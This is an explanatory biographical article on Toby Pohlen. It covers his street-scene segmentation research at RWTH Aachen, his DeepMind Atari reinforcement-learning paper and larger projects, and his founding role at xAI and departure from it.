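# Toby Pohlen: from RWTH Aachen to DeepMind and the founding of xAI

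## Who is Toby Pohlen, and what is known about his career?

Toby Pohlen is a German engineer and one of the twelve founders of xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk announced in July 2023 and that makes the chatbot Grok. He left the company in February 2026. Earlier in his career, he did research on computer vision at RWTH Aachen University, a technical university in western Germany, where he was first author of a paper on labelling street scenes. He later spent about six years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, and was first author of a paper there on Atari video games. He has published as both Tobias and Toby Pohlen, so a search under one name can miss some of his work.

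### The career in dates

Pohlen's years at RWTH Aachen University are harder to date than the rest of his career. On his X profile, which the website SuperX stored in March 2026, he calls himself an RWTH alumnus but gives no degree or year. The university's computer vision group lists the street-scene project and its code on its website, and the paper dates from 2016, which places him in the group by then. It is unclear when he began and whether he left with a bachelor's degree, a master's or a doctorate.

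At a public audio event for xAI's launch in July 2023, Pohlen said he had joined DeepMind "six years ago" (transcript hosted by Readwise), which points to mid-2017. Two other figures together suggest a slightly earlier date. In *xAI org chart*, Beltran (2023) credited him with more than six years at DeepMind. In his farewell to xAI in February 2026, Pohlen counted three years there, which would put his departure from DeepMind in early 2023, some months before xAI's public launch. All of these figures are round numbers that fit 2017 reasonably well but don't establish the month.

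Pohlen's last job title at DeepMind was staff research engineer, according to Beltran. "Staff" is a grade. Beltran's chart lists another founder's ranks at Google as research scientist, senior research scientist and staff research scientist, apparently in rising order. The chart also includes a founder who had been a research scientist at DeepMind, so "engineer" and "scientist" were separate titles there. On his X profile, Pohlen calls himself a former DeepMind engineer. Beltran gives only his most recent title, so it is not clear what he was hired as. The title also doesn't show what he did day to day, because a research engineer can lead a research paper, as Pohlen did with the one on Atari. "Researcher" is therefore a fair description of some of his work, but the sourced title is "research engineer".

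xAI put its founding team on its website on 12 July 2023. Fortune (2023) counted twelve men, Musk included, most of whom had worked at Google or DeepMind in some capacity, and named Pohlen among them. Journalists often call him a co-founder. He himself has preferred "founding member" (on LinkedIn, as Beltran reported) and "founding team" (on X). Two of his colleagues used "cofounder" on their own LinkedIn pages at the time, so the wording seems to have been a matter of personal choice, though nothing public shows whether it also tracked a difference in shares or authority.

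In February 2026 Musk reorganised xAI into four areas, including Macrohard, which Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026) described as an AI software company run by digital agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. Pohlen took charge of Macrohard and left xAI within weeks (Fortune, 2026). His farewell post is time-stamped 01:07 UTC on 27 February, which was still the evening of Thursday the 26th in the United States, so accounts of his departure differ on the date. Sen (2026), in *Elon Musk's xAI Loses Half Its Founders As Toby Pohlen Steps Down*, gives it as "late Thursday".

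Pohlen announced no new job. Business Today (2026) quoted him as planning to sleep for more than eight hours, write down what he had learnt, and then think about what to do next. A month later, his X profile still began with the word "Sleeping." Three other xAI founders, Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss, started a forecasting company called Epochal in November 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future*). Pohlen's activities since the spring of 2026 are not documented.

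### His own account, and how far to trust the sources

Pohlen gave his fullest account of his route into the field at the July 2023 event, in less than a minute. His father taught him some Visual Basic, a programming language for beginners, when he was very young, and he kept programming through his youth. At university he "got really into mathematics and machine learning". His first research was mostly in computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. At DeepMind he turned to imitation learning and reinforcement learning, two ways of training a program to act, and learned a good deal about distributed systems, programs that run across many computers. At xAI he wanted to build products that would bring the technology to everyone.

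The account is modest and rather short on detail. Just before Pohlen's turn, a voice on the recording, Musk's judging by the context, had urged the speakers to brag a little and mention noteworthy work, but Pohlen named no paper or system. Two colleagues who had also come from DeepMind, Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss, both mentioned AlphaStar, the laboratory's program for the strategy game StarCraft II. One has to consult the papers to find out which projects Pohlen was describing in general terms.

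The bylines on Pohlen's papers are the firmest evidence about his career. They show when he published and usually which institution he worked for. By convention in machine learning, the first author is the person who did the most work, so a first authorship is strong evidence of a major contribution. A name in the middle of a list of forty shows only that he was part of the team, not what he did.

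Pohlen's own statements are the best source for his motives and the order of events, but they are less reliable for exact dates because he rounds them. The public copies are also imperfect. The Readwise transcript has no speaker labels and many errors typical of speech-recognition software (Guodong Zhang appears as "Squadron", GPT-3.5 as "GPD 3.5"). Pohlen's passage can still safely be attributed to him because he gives his name at the start and hands over to the next speaker at the end. SuperX preserves the text and time stamps of his posts. It also carries an apparently machine-written character sketch that calls him a "visionary" and lists his supposed beliefs and weaknesses, but this is not evidence of what he thinks.

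Press profiles need the most care, because several that agree may all go back to one statement by Pohlen. Beltran took "founding member" from Pohlen's LinkedIn page, so the phrase is Pohlen's own description. Sen and Business Today both worked from his farewell post. *xAI founding member describes 'grind' to get first Grok model out* (2026), an article about his memories of the company, circulates as a repost on a blog. Details that a newspaper adds may be right, but they need separate support. For example, the Memphis Flyer credits him with designing xAI's logo, which he did not mention in his farewell post. Reports also differ on how many founders had left. Sen's headline says the company had lost half of them, while the Memphis Flyer says Pohlen was the seventh to leave, which is more than half of the twelve.

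### The ideas behind the work

Nearly everything Pohlen has worked on uses neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Its smallest part, a unit, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer feeds the next. Without the simple function, any number of layers would compute only a weighted sum of the original inputs. When the input is a photograph, the first layer receives the colour values of the pixels, and the last layer might produce scores for "road", "car" and "pedestrian".

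Training, rather than a person, sets a network's weights, and an example with one weight shows how. Suppose a program predicts a taxi fare by multiplying the distance by a weight w, which starts at 1. For a ride of 2 kilometres that cost 6 euros, it predicts 2 euros. That is 4 too low, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to w as 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16. The negative sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. Training therefore raises w by a small fraction of the slope's size, say 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, to 1.8. The prediction is now 3.60 euros and the squared error is 5.76. Repeated steps bring w close to 3, the right price per kilometre for this ride. A real network has millions of weights or more, and the computer finds the slope for each by working backwards through the layers, but it adjusts each weight in the same way.

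In Pohlen's Aachen years, the standard tool for images was the convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so the network needs to learn a pattern such as an edge only once. In the talk *Convolutional Neural Networks in Computer Vision*, Leibe (2017), the head of the Aachen group, listed semantic image segmentation among the main applications. Pohlen's 2016 paper is about this task, which means assigning every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian.

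The taxi program had the right answer for its example, but often no right answer is available. In a long game, nobody can say which move at minute three was correct, and there is only a score. Reinforcement learning handles such cases by training a program through trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. AlphaStar learned partly this way, through self-play, or playing against versions of itself.

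Take a much smaller game. A program stands at a fork. If it goes left, it gets 5 points at once and the game ends. If it goes right, it gets nothing for that move or the two after it, and 10 points for the fourth. Which is better depends on the discount factor, a number below 1, usually written γ, that sets how much later rewards count against immediate ones. A reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.9 the right-hand path is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29 points, more than 5. With γ = 0.7 it is worth only 3.43, and the program should go left. The figure 7.29 is the action value of going right at the fork: the total future reward, discounted in this way, that the program expects after taking that action in that situation. In symbols,

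Q(s, a) = the average of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where s is the situation, a the action, and r₀, r₁, r₂ the rewards that follow, provided that the program goes on to play well.

The program has to estimate these values. One common method is to update the estimate after every move, setting it to the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next situation. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. The first time the program completes the right-hand path, only the last move gains any value, which is 10. On the second run the move before it gets 0.9 × 10 = 9, on the third run the one before that gets 8.1, and on the fourth the choice at the fork reaches 7.29. Because a distant reward takes many runs to affect the estimates for early moves, learning is seriously difficult in a game of thousands of moves. Another difficulty is that a program that always picks the action with the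 highest estimate may find the 5 points on the left and never discover the 10, so it also has to try actions with lower estimates.

Imitation learning avoids much of this by training the program on recorded examples of expert behaviour, called demonstrations, and it needs no reward. If an expert went right at the fork in all fifty recorded games, a network can learn to do the same in the way the taxi program learned its fare, with the situation as the input and the expert's move as the correct answer. The method is weaker over long stretches. A program that copies the expert correctly 99 times in 100 has only about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 200 moves without a mistake, and after a mistake it may face a situation that no expert ever got into, so it has no example to copy.

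The two methods can therefore complement each other. If a reward requires twenty correct moves in a row and there are four possible moves each time, a program choosing at random will reach it about once in a trillion attempts. A demonstration shows the program that the reward exists and how to reach it, and the program can then improve on the expert through trial and error. Pohlen's Atari paper belongs to this line of work.

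A research engineer in an AI laboratory turns such ideas into working programs, and often contributes to the ideas too. At the July 2023 event, Kroiss described his six years on DeepMind's reinforcement learning team as mostly the engineering side of building large agents. This is a job in itself because of the scale. If a program needs a billion frames of a video game to learn from, and one copy of the game produces a thousand frames a second, generating them would take eleven and a half days. A hundred copies on separate machines would take under three hours, but somebody would have to write software that gathers their experience in one place, sends the updated weights back out, and keeps running when a machine fails. If the program still plays badly at the end, the engineer has to investigate whether the method is wrong or the software has a bug, because either could produce the same low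 score.

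## What did he work on at RWTH Aachen?

Pohlen's documented research at Aachen is about semantic segmentation, the labelling of every pixel in an image, applied to street scenes photographed from a car. *Full-Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Segmentation in Street Scenes* (Pohlen et al., 2016) proposed a network design for this task, the full-resolution residual network (FRRN). Pohlen wrote the paper with Alexander Hermans, Markus Mathias and Bastian Leibe, the head of the group. They do not state who did what, but Pohlen is listed first and the code is in his personal account on GitHub, a site for sharing software, so he evidently had a large part in both the design and the programming.

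Pohlen, Hermans and colleagues (2017) published the final version that July at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences. They list it as an oral on the group's website, which means the organisers chose it for a talk as well as for the proceedings.

### Why recognition and precision conflict

A convolutional network for images usually contains pooling layers. A typical pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block, which halves the height and width of the grid. After four such layers, one value represents a square of 16×16 pixels. This helps the network recognise things because each value depends on a larger part of the picture. A wheel and a windscreen can then count together as evidence for a car, and a small shift of the car changes very little. But a value that represents 256 pixels cannot show which of them belong to a lamp post five pixels wide. A network without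 pooling finds edges well but is poor at telling what lies between them.

Other groups had mostly tried to recover the detail afterwards. Some added a decoder, a second half of the network that enlarges the small grid again. Others smoothed the output with a conditional random field, a statistical method that pushes nearby pixels of similar colour towards the same label. Most also began with a network whose weights had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with one label per picture. Such pretraining saves time and usually raises the score, but it makes it harder to change the architecture, because new parts often do not fit into a network whose weights are already set. The Aachen group wanted a new architecture, so it trained from scratch.

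### One unit, step by step

An FRRN has two parallel streams of values. The full-resolution stream keeps the height and width of the input image throughout. The pooling stream shrinks in the first half of the network and grows back in the second. A chain of units connects the streams, and each unit reads from and writes to both.

Take a unit at a depth where the pooling stream is 16 times smaller than the input in each direction. For an input of 512×1024 pixels, its grid measures 32×64. The unit works as follows:

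1. It shrinks a copy of the full-resolution stream to 32×64 by pooling.
2. It joins this copy to the pooling stream, so that each position holds both sets of values.
3. It applies two 3×3 convolutions. Each computes new values for a position from that position and its eight neighbours, then rescales them and turns negative numbers into zero.
4. It passes the result on as the new pooling stream.
5. It also sends the result through a 1×1 convolution, which adjusts how many values each position has, enlarges it to 512×1024, and adds it to the full-resolution stream as a correction.

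In the last step, the unit enlarges the grid by repeating each value over a 16×16 block. Pohlen and colleagues found that this worked better than interpolating smoothly. A correction from this depth is therefore too blocky to produce a fine edge. Fine edges have to come from detail already in the full-resolution stream and from units that work on larger grids.

If z stands for the full-resolution stream, y for the pooling stream and n for the number of the unit, the two outputs are

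z_n = z_(n−1) + H(y_(n−1), z_(n−1))

y_n = G(y_(n−1), z_(n−1))

G covers the first three steps, and H covers the same steps plus the 1×1 convolution and the enlargement. The first equation has the form of a residual unit, a network block that adds a computed correction to its input. Kaiming He and colleagues introduced residual units in earlier work on networks called ResNets. The network would be an ordinary chain of layers if H were always zero, and a plain ResNet if G were always zero.

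When an ordinary chain of layers is trained, the slope of the error for an early layer contains one factor for every layer after it. If each factor is 0.5, twenty layers reduce the signal to less than a millionth of its size, and the early weights hardly change. In the full-resolution stream, the value z_m after a later unit m is z_n plus all the corrections added in between, so the slope of z_m with respect to z_n is 1 plus the slopes of those corrections. The 1 stays the same however many units lie between, so part of the training signal reaches the early units undiminished.

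The pooling stream has no such sum, so weights that affected only that stream would not benefit. H reuses the output of G so that every weight in the unit influences the full-resolution stream and receives the direct signal.

### Training on the hardest pixels

Most pixels in a street scene are easy to classify. A network soon learns that the grey area in front of the car is road, and further training on it helps little. Pohlen and colleagues therefore used a loss, or measure of error, that counts only the K pixels where the network gives the correct class the lowest probability. They took this loss from earlier work by Zifeng Wu and colleagues.

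Suppose a picture has six pixels, and the network gives their correct classes probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.95, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The loss for a pixel is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so it is almost zero for the first pixel and 2.3 for the last. The average loss over all six is 0.57. With K = 2, only the two pixels with the lowest probabilities count, so the average rises to 1.61 and all of the training signal comes from those two.

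Memory was a bigger obstacle. A 512×1024 image has more than half a million pixels, and every unit produces new full-resolution values for all of them. Training normally keeps these intermediate values until the backward pass needs them, but a graphics processor did not have enough memory to hold them all. The group therefore split the network into blocks and recomputed the values block by block. The program runs forward, keeps only the last block's intermediate values, uses them to compute that block's gradients, and then discards them. It then runs forward again to the block before, and repeats this until it reaches the input. If each run starts from the image, a network of four blocks needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 block computations instead of 4. Two other papers from 2016 also saved memory by spending more time on computation. A trained network does not need this method to label new images,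 because labelling involves no backward pass.

The paper's appendix contains a small piece of mathematics on brightness. To make the network less dependent on lighting, the program alters each training image at random by replacing every pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, with x to the power γ. A γ below 1 brightens the image and a γ above 1 darkens it. Drawing γ evenly from 0.25 to 1.75 looks fair, but the lowest value turns a mid-grey of 0.5 into 0.84 while the highest only takes it down to 0.30, so the images come out too bright on the whole. Pohlen and colleagues instead drew a number Z evenly from a range centred on zero and set

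γ = log(0.5 + Z/√2) / log(0.5 − Z/√2)

With Z = 0.2, γ is 0.43, and with Z = −0.2 it is 2.31, or 1/0.43, so the brightening and darkening curves are mirror images. The paper plots the reduced bias but does not measure its effect on the segmentation score.

### The results on Cityscapes

The group tested the design on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 cities. It has 5,000 images with careful labels for every pixel, split into 2,975 for training, 500 for validation (checking a network during development) and 1,525 for the final test. The organisers keep the test labels private and score submissions on their own server.

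The usual score is mean intersection over union, or mean IoU. Suppose 100 pixels show a car, a network labels 90 pixels as car, and 80 of those labels are correct. Then 110 pixels show a car, are labelled as car, or both, so the IoU is 80/110, or 73 per cent. Cityscapes' *Benchmark Suite* gives the formula as TP/(TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correctly labelled car pixels, FP the number wrongly labelled as car, and FN the number of car pixels the network missed. The server adds up these counts over the whole test set before dividing. Mean IoU averages the scores for 19 classes, so walls count as much as road although they cover far less of the picture.

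The cleanest test of the design compared it with a similar ResNet on the validation set. Pohlen and colleagues built the ResNet by replacing their own units with ordinary residual units and adding direct connections from the shrinking half of the network to the growing half. They trained both networks on quarter-resolution images for 45,000 steps. FRRN A, the smaller FRRN, scored 65.7% and the ResNet 62.8%. FRRN A had about 6% more weights (17.7 million against 16.7 million), which could account for a little of the difference. They report one score for each network, so it is not known how much either score would vary if the network were trained again.

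For the main result, they trained a larger version, FRRN B, on half-resolution images and enlarged its output to full size. It scored 71.8% on the test set, matching the best published method in their comparison. They compared it with LRR (Golnaz Ghiasi and Charless Fowlkes), Adelaide (Guosheng Lin and colleagues) and Dilation (Fisher Yu and Vladlen Koltun). The coarse labels in the table are rough outlines that Cityscapes supplies for about 20,000 further images.

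| Network | Training images | Pretrained | Coarse labels | Mean IoU | Poles | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRRN B | half resolution | no | no | 71.8% | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| LRR | full resolution | yes | yes | 71.8% | 59.4% | 51.2% |
| Adelaide | full resolution | yes | no | 71.6% | 51.1% | 61.1% |
| LRR | full resolution | yes | no | 69.7% | 58.6% | 43.6% |
| Dilation | full resolution | yes | no | 67.1% | 53.2% | 45.5% |

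FRRN B matched LRR with smaller images, no pretraining and fewer labels. Pohlen and colleagues believed they were the first to reach the state of the art on Cityscapes without pretraining. Any lead FRRN B had among published systems was short-lived. RefineNet, a pretrained network that Lin and colleagues described in the same month, has a score of 73.6% in the Cityscapes results table.

The standard score barely reflects how accurate the outlines are, since most pixels lie well inside an object. The group therefore ran a separate test on the validation set, counting only pixels within a set distance of a true boundary, and varied that distance from 1 to 80 pixels. FRRN B beat LRR and Dilation at every distance, even though Ghiasi and Fowlkes had designed LRR for clean boundaries. The group could not include Adelaide because its code was not public. The scores for poles fit the same pattern: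 FRRN B was 11 points ahead of Adelaide. The group also tried smoothing with a conditional random field and searched through several thousand settings, but this added only about half a point and they left it out.

The network was weaker on trucks, where it scored 12 points below Adelaide, and on motorcycles, where it scored 53.5% against 61.6%. Trucks are large and have little outline for their area, so the errors probably lie in recognition. Lack of pretraining cannot be the whole reason, because Dilation and the version of LRR without coarse labels were pretrained and did even worse on trucks. FRRN B also did less well on a second Cityscapes score, which gives more weight to the pixels of small objects. *Residual Conv-Deconv Grid Network for Semantic Segmentation* (Fourure, Emonet and colleagues, 2017) lists 45.5% for FRRN and 51.7% for Adelaide on that score. Training at half resolution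 may have contributed, because it removes three quarters of a distant pedestrian's pixels. "Full resolution" in the network's name refers to the size of the image it receives, and training on the original 1024×2048 images took too much memory even with the recomputation. Pohlen and his colleagues expected full-size training to raise the score, but the paper reports no result for it.

### What later networks took from it

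The most direct successor is GridNet, which Fourure and colleagues introduced in 2017. It has five streams at different resolutions, compared with FRRN's two, and connections between neighbouring streams. Removing some of these connections gives an FRRN, so Fourure and colleagues call their design a generalisation of FRRN. However, GridNet scored 69.45% on the test set, below FRRN's 71.8%.

FRRN is less closely linked to HRNet, a later network that also keeps several resolutions side by side. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep High-Resolution Representation Learning for Visual Recognition*, name GridNet, but not FRRN, among HRNet's closest relatives. They describe FRRN as an extension of U-Net, an older design that shrinks an image and enlarges it again, and the survey *Semantic Image Segmentation* (2023) also places FRRN among such networks. HRNet's largest stream runs at a quarter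 of the input's height and width, which avoids much of the memory use that limited FRRN.

FRRN lasted longer as a benchmark for training from scratch. *Auto-DeepLab* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used an automated search to find a segmentation architecture and compared the result with FRRN B, still the best earlier network without pretraining in the paper's table. The new network scored 80.4% on the test set, 8.6 points more than FRRN B. Adding coarse labels to the training data raised its score to 82.1%, about the same as the leading pretrained networks of the time.

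Newer models have far surpassed the Aachen scores. *A3-FPN* (2026) reports 79.93% to 81.54% with a mid-sized network, depending on the training method, and Ultralytics reports up to 83.6% for its YOLO26 vision models. Both sets of figures come from the validation images, so they are not strictly comparable with FRRN B's test score, but the gap of eight to twelve points is too wide for that to matter much.

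### The published code

Pohlen released the software along with the paper. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Full Resolution Residual Networks for Semantic Image Segmentation*, a catalogue entry for the code, he created the GitHub repository on 22 November 2016 and last changed it on 27 July 2017. The repository contains programs for training an FRRN and for viewing its output on the validation images. According to the instructions by Pohlen and colleagues, the training program also accepts a third version of the network, FRRN C, and can crop full-resolution images. The paper describes neither feature, and the instructions include no scores for them.

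A second release, Chianti, is a library that loads and alters training images in the background so that the graphics processor doesn't have to wait for the next batch. Pohlen and colleagues listed it as a requirement in one version of the FRRN instructions. Pohlen (2017) wrote it mainly for segmentation, where any change to an image's geometry must also be made to its label map. Both releases carry an open licence with two copyright lines for 2017, one for Pohlen and one for Google Inc. The licence texts give no reason for the second line, but it is consistent with his move to Google's DeepMind around the middle of that year.

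## What did he work on at DeepMind?

Pohlen's main documented work at DeepMind is a program that learned to play Atari video games. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) presented it in May of that year, roughly a year after he joined the laboratory. He is the first of 13 authors, twelve of them at DeepMind and one at Google Brain, another Google AI group. He is also a mid-list author on three much larger projects.

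### Why some Atari games were so hard

Atari games became a standard test of reinforcement learning after Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. This software lets a program play Atari 2600 games by receiving the screen and the score and choosing joystick moves. The usual benchmark has 57 games. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind showed that a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates from the screen how much future reward each move will bring, could match people on many of the games. Later versions scored far higher on most games but still learned almost nothing on a few.

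Pohlen and colleagues put these failures down to three problems:

- **Rewards of very different sizes.** Some games pay out single points and others thousands, and large values can make training unstable. DQN therefore clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. In Bowling, knocking down one pin then counts as much as knocking down all ten.
- **Long time horizons.** In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of keys, ladders and traps, several hundred steps can separate one reward from the next. With the usual discount factor of 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps only 0.7% of its value. With 0.999 it keeps 61%.
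- **Exploration.** Random moves may never reach the first reward in such a game.

Their program, Ape-X DQfD, combines two earlier DeepMind systems. Ape-X, by Dan Horgan and colleagues, collects experience from many copies of a game at once, and DQfD, by Todd Hester and colleagues, adds human demonstrations to a deep Q-network. Horgan and Hester also co-wrote the new paper. The program's solutions to the first two problems were new.

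### Compressing the values

Pohlen and his co-authors left the rewards alone and compressed the action values instead, with the function

h(z) = sign(z)(√(|z| + 1) − 1) + εz

where sign(z) is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones, and ε is 0.01. A value of 10,000 becomes √10,001 − 1 + 100, or about 199. A value of 1 becomes √2 − 1 + 0.01, or about 0.42. The network has to cover a range of about 470 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1, and a larger value still gives a larger output.

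Researchers call the usual update rule, the reward plus γ times the best next estimate, the Bellman operator. In the transformed version, the program decodes the next estimate, does the sum in real points, and compresses the result:

target = h(r + γ h⁻¹(Q(s′, a′)))

Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation, a′ the best action there, and h⁻¹ the inverse of h. Suppose the reward is 100, γ is 0.999, and the network's output for the next situation is 199. Applying h⁻¹ to 199 gives about 10,000. Multiplying that by γ and adding the reward gives 9,990 + 100 = 10,090, and applying h to the result gives a target of about 200.4.

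The small term εz limits how much decoding can magnify an error. Without it, the inverse for positive outputs y would be (y + 1)² − 1, which gets steeper without limit, so a slight error in a large output would become a much larger error in points. With ε = 0.01, decoding can magnify an error by a factor of at most 100.

Pohlen and colleagues proved that in a game without chance, repeating this update leads to h of the true optimal values. Since h preserves order, the best move stays the best. The guarantee fails in games with chance, because averaging compressed values gives a different result from compressing their average. For example, an even chance of 0 or 100 points is worth 50 on average, more than a certain 40. After compression, however, the gamble averages 5.0 and the certain 40 becomes 5.8, so the program would learn to choose the 40. For games with chance, they could prove only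 that the estimates converge if γ is below 1/51, or about 0.02, and even then perhaps not to the right values, whereas they used 0.999. They acknowledged this gap and left it for later work, so the case for h in such games rests on experiments.

### Keeping a long horizon stable

Raising the discount factor γ to 0.999 extends the effective horizon from about 100 steps to about 1,000, but it also makes neighbouring situations hard to tell apart. If a reward of 10,000 lies just ahead, waiting one more step lowers its value by 100 when γ is 0.99 and by 10 when γ is 0.999. Successive screens also look almost the same. Changing the weights to raise the estimate for one screen therefore tends to raise the estimate for the next, and that second estimate is part of the target for the first. Each correction can push the target further away, until the values diverge.

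Programs of the DQN type already guard against this to some extent by computing targets with an older copy of the network. Ape-X DQfD refreshed that copy every 2,500 training steps. Pohlen and his co-authors added a temporal consistency loss, a penalty on any change to the estimate for the next situation:

L_TC = L(Q_new(s′, a′) − Q_old(s′, a′))

Q_new is the network in training, Q_old is the older copy, and L is half the squared difference for differences up to 1 and grows linearly after that. Training can then change the estimate for the current screen without also shifting the estimate for the next one. Ishan Durugkar and Peter Stone had described the problem in 2017, but their remedy worked only on toy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

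### Demonstrations and 128 actors

The program relied for exploration on recordings of an expert player, who had played between three and twelve episodes of each game, usually five. 128 copies of the program, known as actors, also played in parallel. Each made random moves at its own fixed rate, from one move in 1,000 to one in ten, so some departed from the current strategy more often than others.

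A separate process, the learner, trained the network on batches of 256 steps, 192 from the actors and 64 from the expert. It picked steps with large errors more often. The learner applied the same value updates to the expert's steps as to the actors' steps, so the network's value estimates reflected distant rewards before any actor had reached them.

The learner also applied an imitation loss to the expert's best episode in each game. This loss penalizes the network unless it values the expert's move above every other move by a margin of about 1. If the network values the expert's move at 5 and the best alternative at 4.7, the penalty is 4.7 + 1 − 5 = 0.7. If it values the alternative at 3.5, there is no penalty. The original DQfD applied this loss to all the demonstrations and first trained on them alone. Ape-X DQfD mixed demonstrations with the agent's own experience from the start.

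### Results on 42 games

Pohlen and colleagues tested the program on the 42 games for which they had demonstrations, using the same settings for every game. It did at least as well as an average human on 39 games with the standard network and on 40 with a somewhat larger one. Rainbow, the best earlier program in their comparison, did so on 32. The larger network also matched or beat the expert's best episode on 34 games.

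The table shows the larger network on five games. The first column of scores gives the best result among Rainbow, DQfD and Ape-X.

| Game | Best earlier program | Ape-X DQfD, larger network | Average human | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,638 | 27,927 | 4,753 | 34,900 |
| Private Eye | 42,457 | 100,725 | 69,571 | 72,800 |
| Pitfall! | 57 | 3,998 | 6,464 | 47,821 |
| Solaris | 3,560 | 3,429 | 12,327 | 17,840 |
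| Bowling | 97 | 211 | 161 | 149 |

Ape-X DQfD was the first deep reinforcement learning program to complete the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. In its best episode of the game, it matched the expert's score in less time, so it did more than copy the expert. It scored below the average human on only two games, Pitfall! and Solaris.

Reaching "human level" can mean little on some games. In the paper's score table, random play gets 20,452 points on Video Pinball, while the average human gets only 17,668. The figure of 40 games comes from a test in which games start in the usual place after a short idle period. In a second test, which started from positions that human players had reached, the larger network beat the average human on 36 games. Its score on Ms. Pac-Man fell from 20,873 to 4,007. The earlier programs also lost points on many games in this test, so learning routes from a familiar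 start was a general weakness.

The comparison with Ape-X is uneven. Ape-X had 360 actors, while a lack of computing resources limited Pohlen and his co-authors to 128, but they gave only their own program the larger network. Even with the standard network, Ape-X did at least as well on 28 of the 42 games and had a higher median score. The new method's clear improvement was in consistency.

To see which parts mattered, the authors removed them one at a time on six games:

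- With the ordinary Bellman operator, training stayed stable but scores were much lower.
- Without the temporal consistency loss, the program learned faster at first. Then its performance collapsed, and the process often crashed with numerical errors.
- Without any demonstrations, scores fell severely on the games with rare rewards. On Seaquest, where random moves soon find rewards, the demonstrations were no help and may have done harm.
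- Without the imitation loss alone, little changed.

The last two results together show that the demonstrations helped mainly by putting rewarding situations into the training data, and that the pressure to copy the expert's moves added little. Pohlen and his colleagues also tried existing alternatives to their two new techniques. PopArt, which rescales the targets as training proceeds, did much worse than h, and Durugkar and Stone's method did not work at all in this setting.

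### The objection about demonstrations, and what came next

The main reason to discount the results on the hardest games is that the program learned from human demonstrations. An expert had already found the way through Montezuma's Revenge, so the program did not have to solve the exploration problem itself. It also could not be tested fairly on the 15 games without recordings. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) made the similar point that no algorithm had made large gains on the hard games without either doing worse on other games or relying on human demonstrations. It cited Pohlen's paper as the one that relied on demonstrations. Bilal Piot was the second author of both papers.

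Agent57 passed the human baseline on all 57 games, including Pitfall! and Solaris. Instead of expert demonstrations, it used a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. It learned 32 strategies that differed in the weight of this bonus and in their discount factor, which ranged from 0.99 to 0.9999. A controller chose among them based on their scores. Early in training on many games, it mostly chose strategies that explored more and gave less weight to distant rewards, and it later moved to ones that gave those rewards more weight.

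Agent57 passed the human baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion for the last one, Skiing, where the only reward comes at the end of the run. At the console's 60 frames a second, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of play. The Skiing results also support what Pohlen and his co-authors had written about long horizons. A discount factor of 0.9999 was enough to get an older program, R2D2, past the human baseline on Skiing, but the same setting made it very unstable across the full set of games.

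Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues later trained another program, Agent57, on targets that used the compression function h devised by Pohlen and his co-authors, and they credited the 2018 paper. According to them, the original R2D2, also from 2018, had trained on transformed values too. They also tested h for combining the estimates for the game's reward and the novelty bonus, but it made little difference and they chose a plain sum.

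Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, then reduced the amount of play needed. Their agent, MEME, passed the human baseline on all 57 games within 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, again without demonstrations. One of its main changes has much the same purpose as the temporal consistency loss. When an estimate has already drifted far from the one given by an older copy of the network, MEME skips any training step that would push it further. Removing this safeguard and going back to using the older copy for training targets hurt performance more than any other change tested.

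Agent57 and MEME thus settled the question behind Pohlen's paper by showing that one algorithm could reach human level across the whole benchmark. Two harder goals remained open in 2022. The first was to play every game with a single set of weights, which Kapturowski and colleagues proposed as a next step. MEME still trained a separate network for each game. The second was optimal play, which on some games requires a score well above the human baseline.

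### AlphaStar, Gopher and DeepNash

AlphaStar, which DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2019, plays StarCraft II, a game in which opponents build economies and armies in real time and see only part of the map. It first learned to predict the moves in recorded human games, which placed it above 84% of ranked players. Versions of it then trained for 44 days in a league, some of them only to find weaknesses in the others. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reported a final rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. As on Atari, human examples were vital for exploration. In a simplified version of the experiment, the program reached a rating of 1,540 with all its uses of human data and 149 with none.

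The paper has 42 authors, and its contributions note lists Pohlen among 32 people who "designed and built AlphaStar". He is not among the 20 it marks as equal contributors, who include the future xAI founders Igor Babuschkin and Manuel Kroiss. So he worked on the system itself, not only as an adviser or manager, but the note does not specify which part he worked on.

Gopher was a language model, a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text, and it had 280 billion weights. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues tested it on 152 tasks in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). It beat the best earlier language models on about 81% of the tasks that allowed a comparison. The gains were large in reading comprehension and fact-checking and smaller in mathematics and logic.

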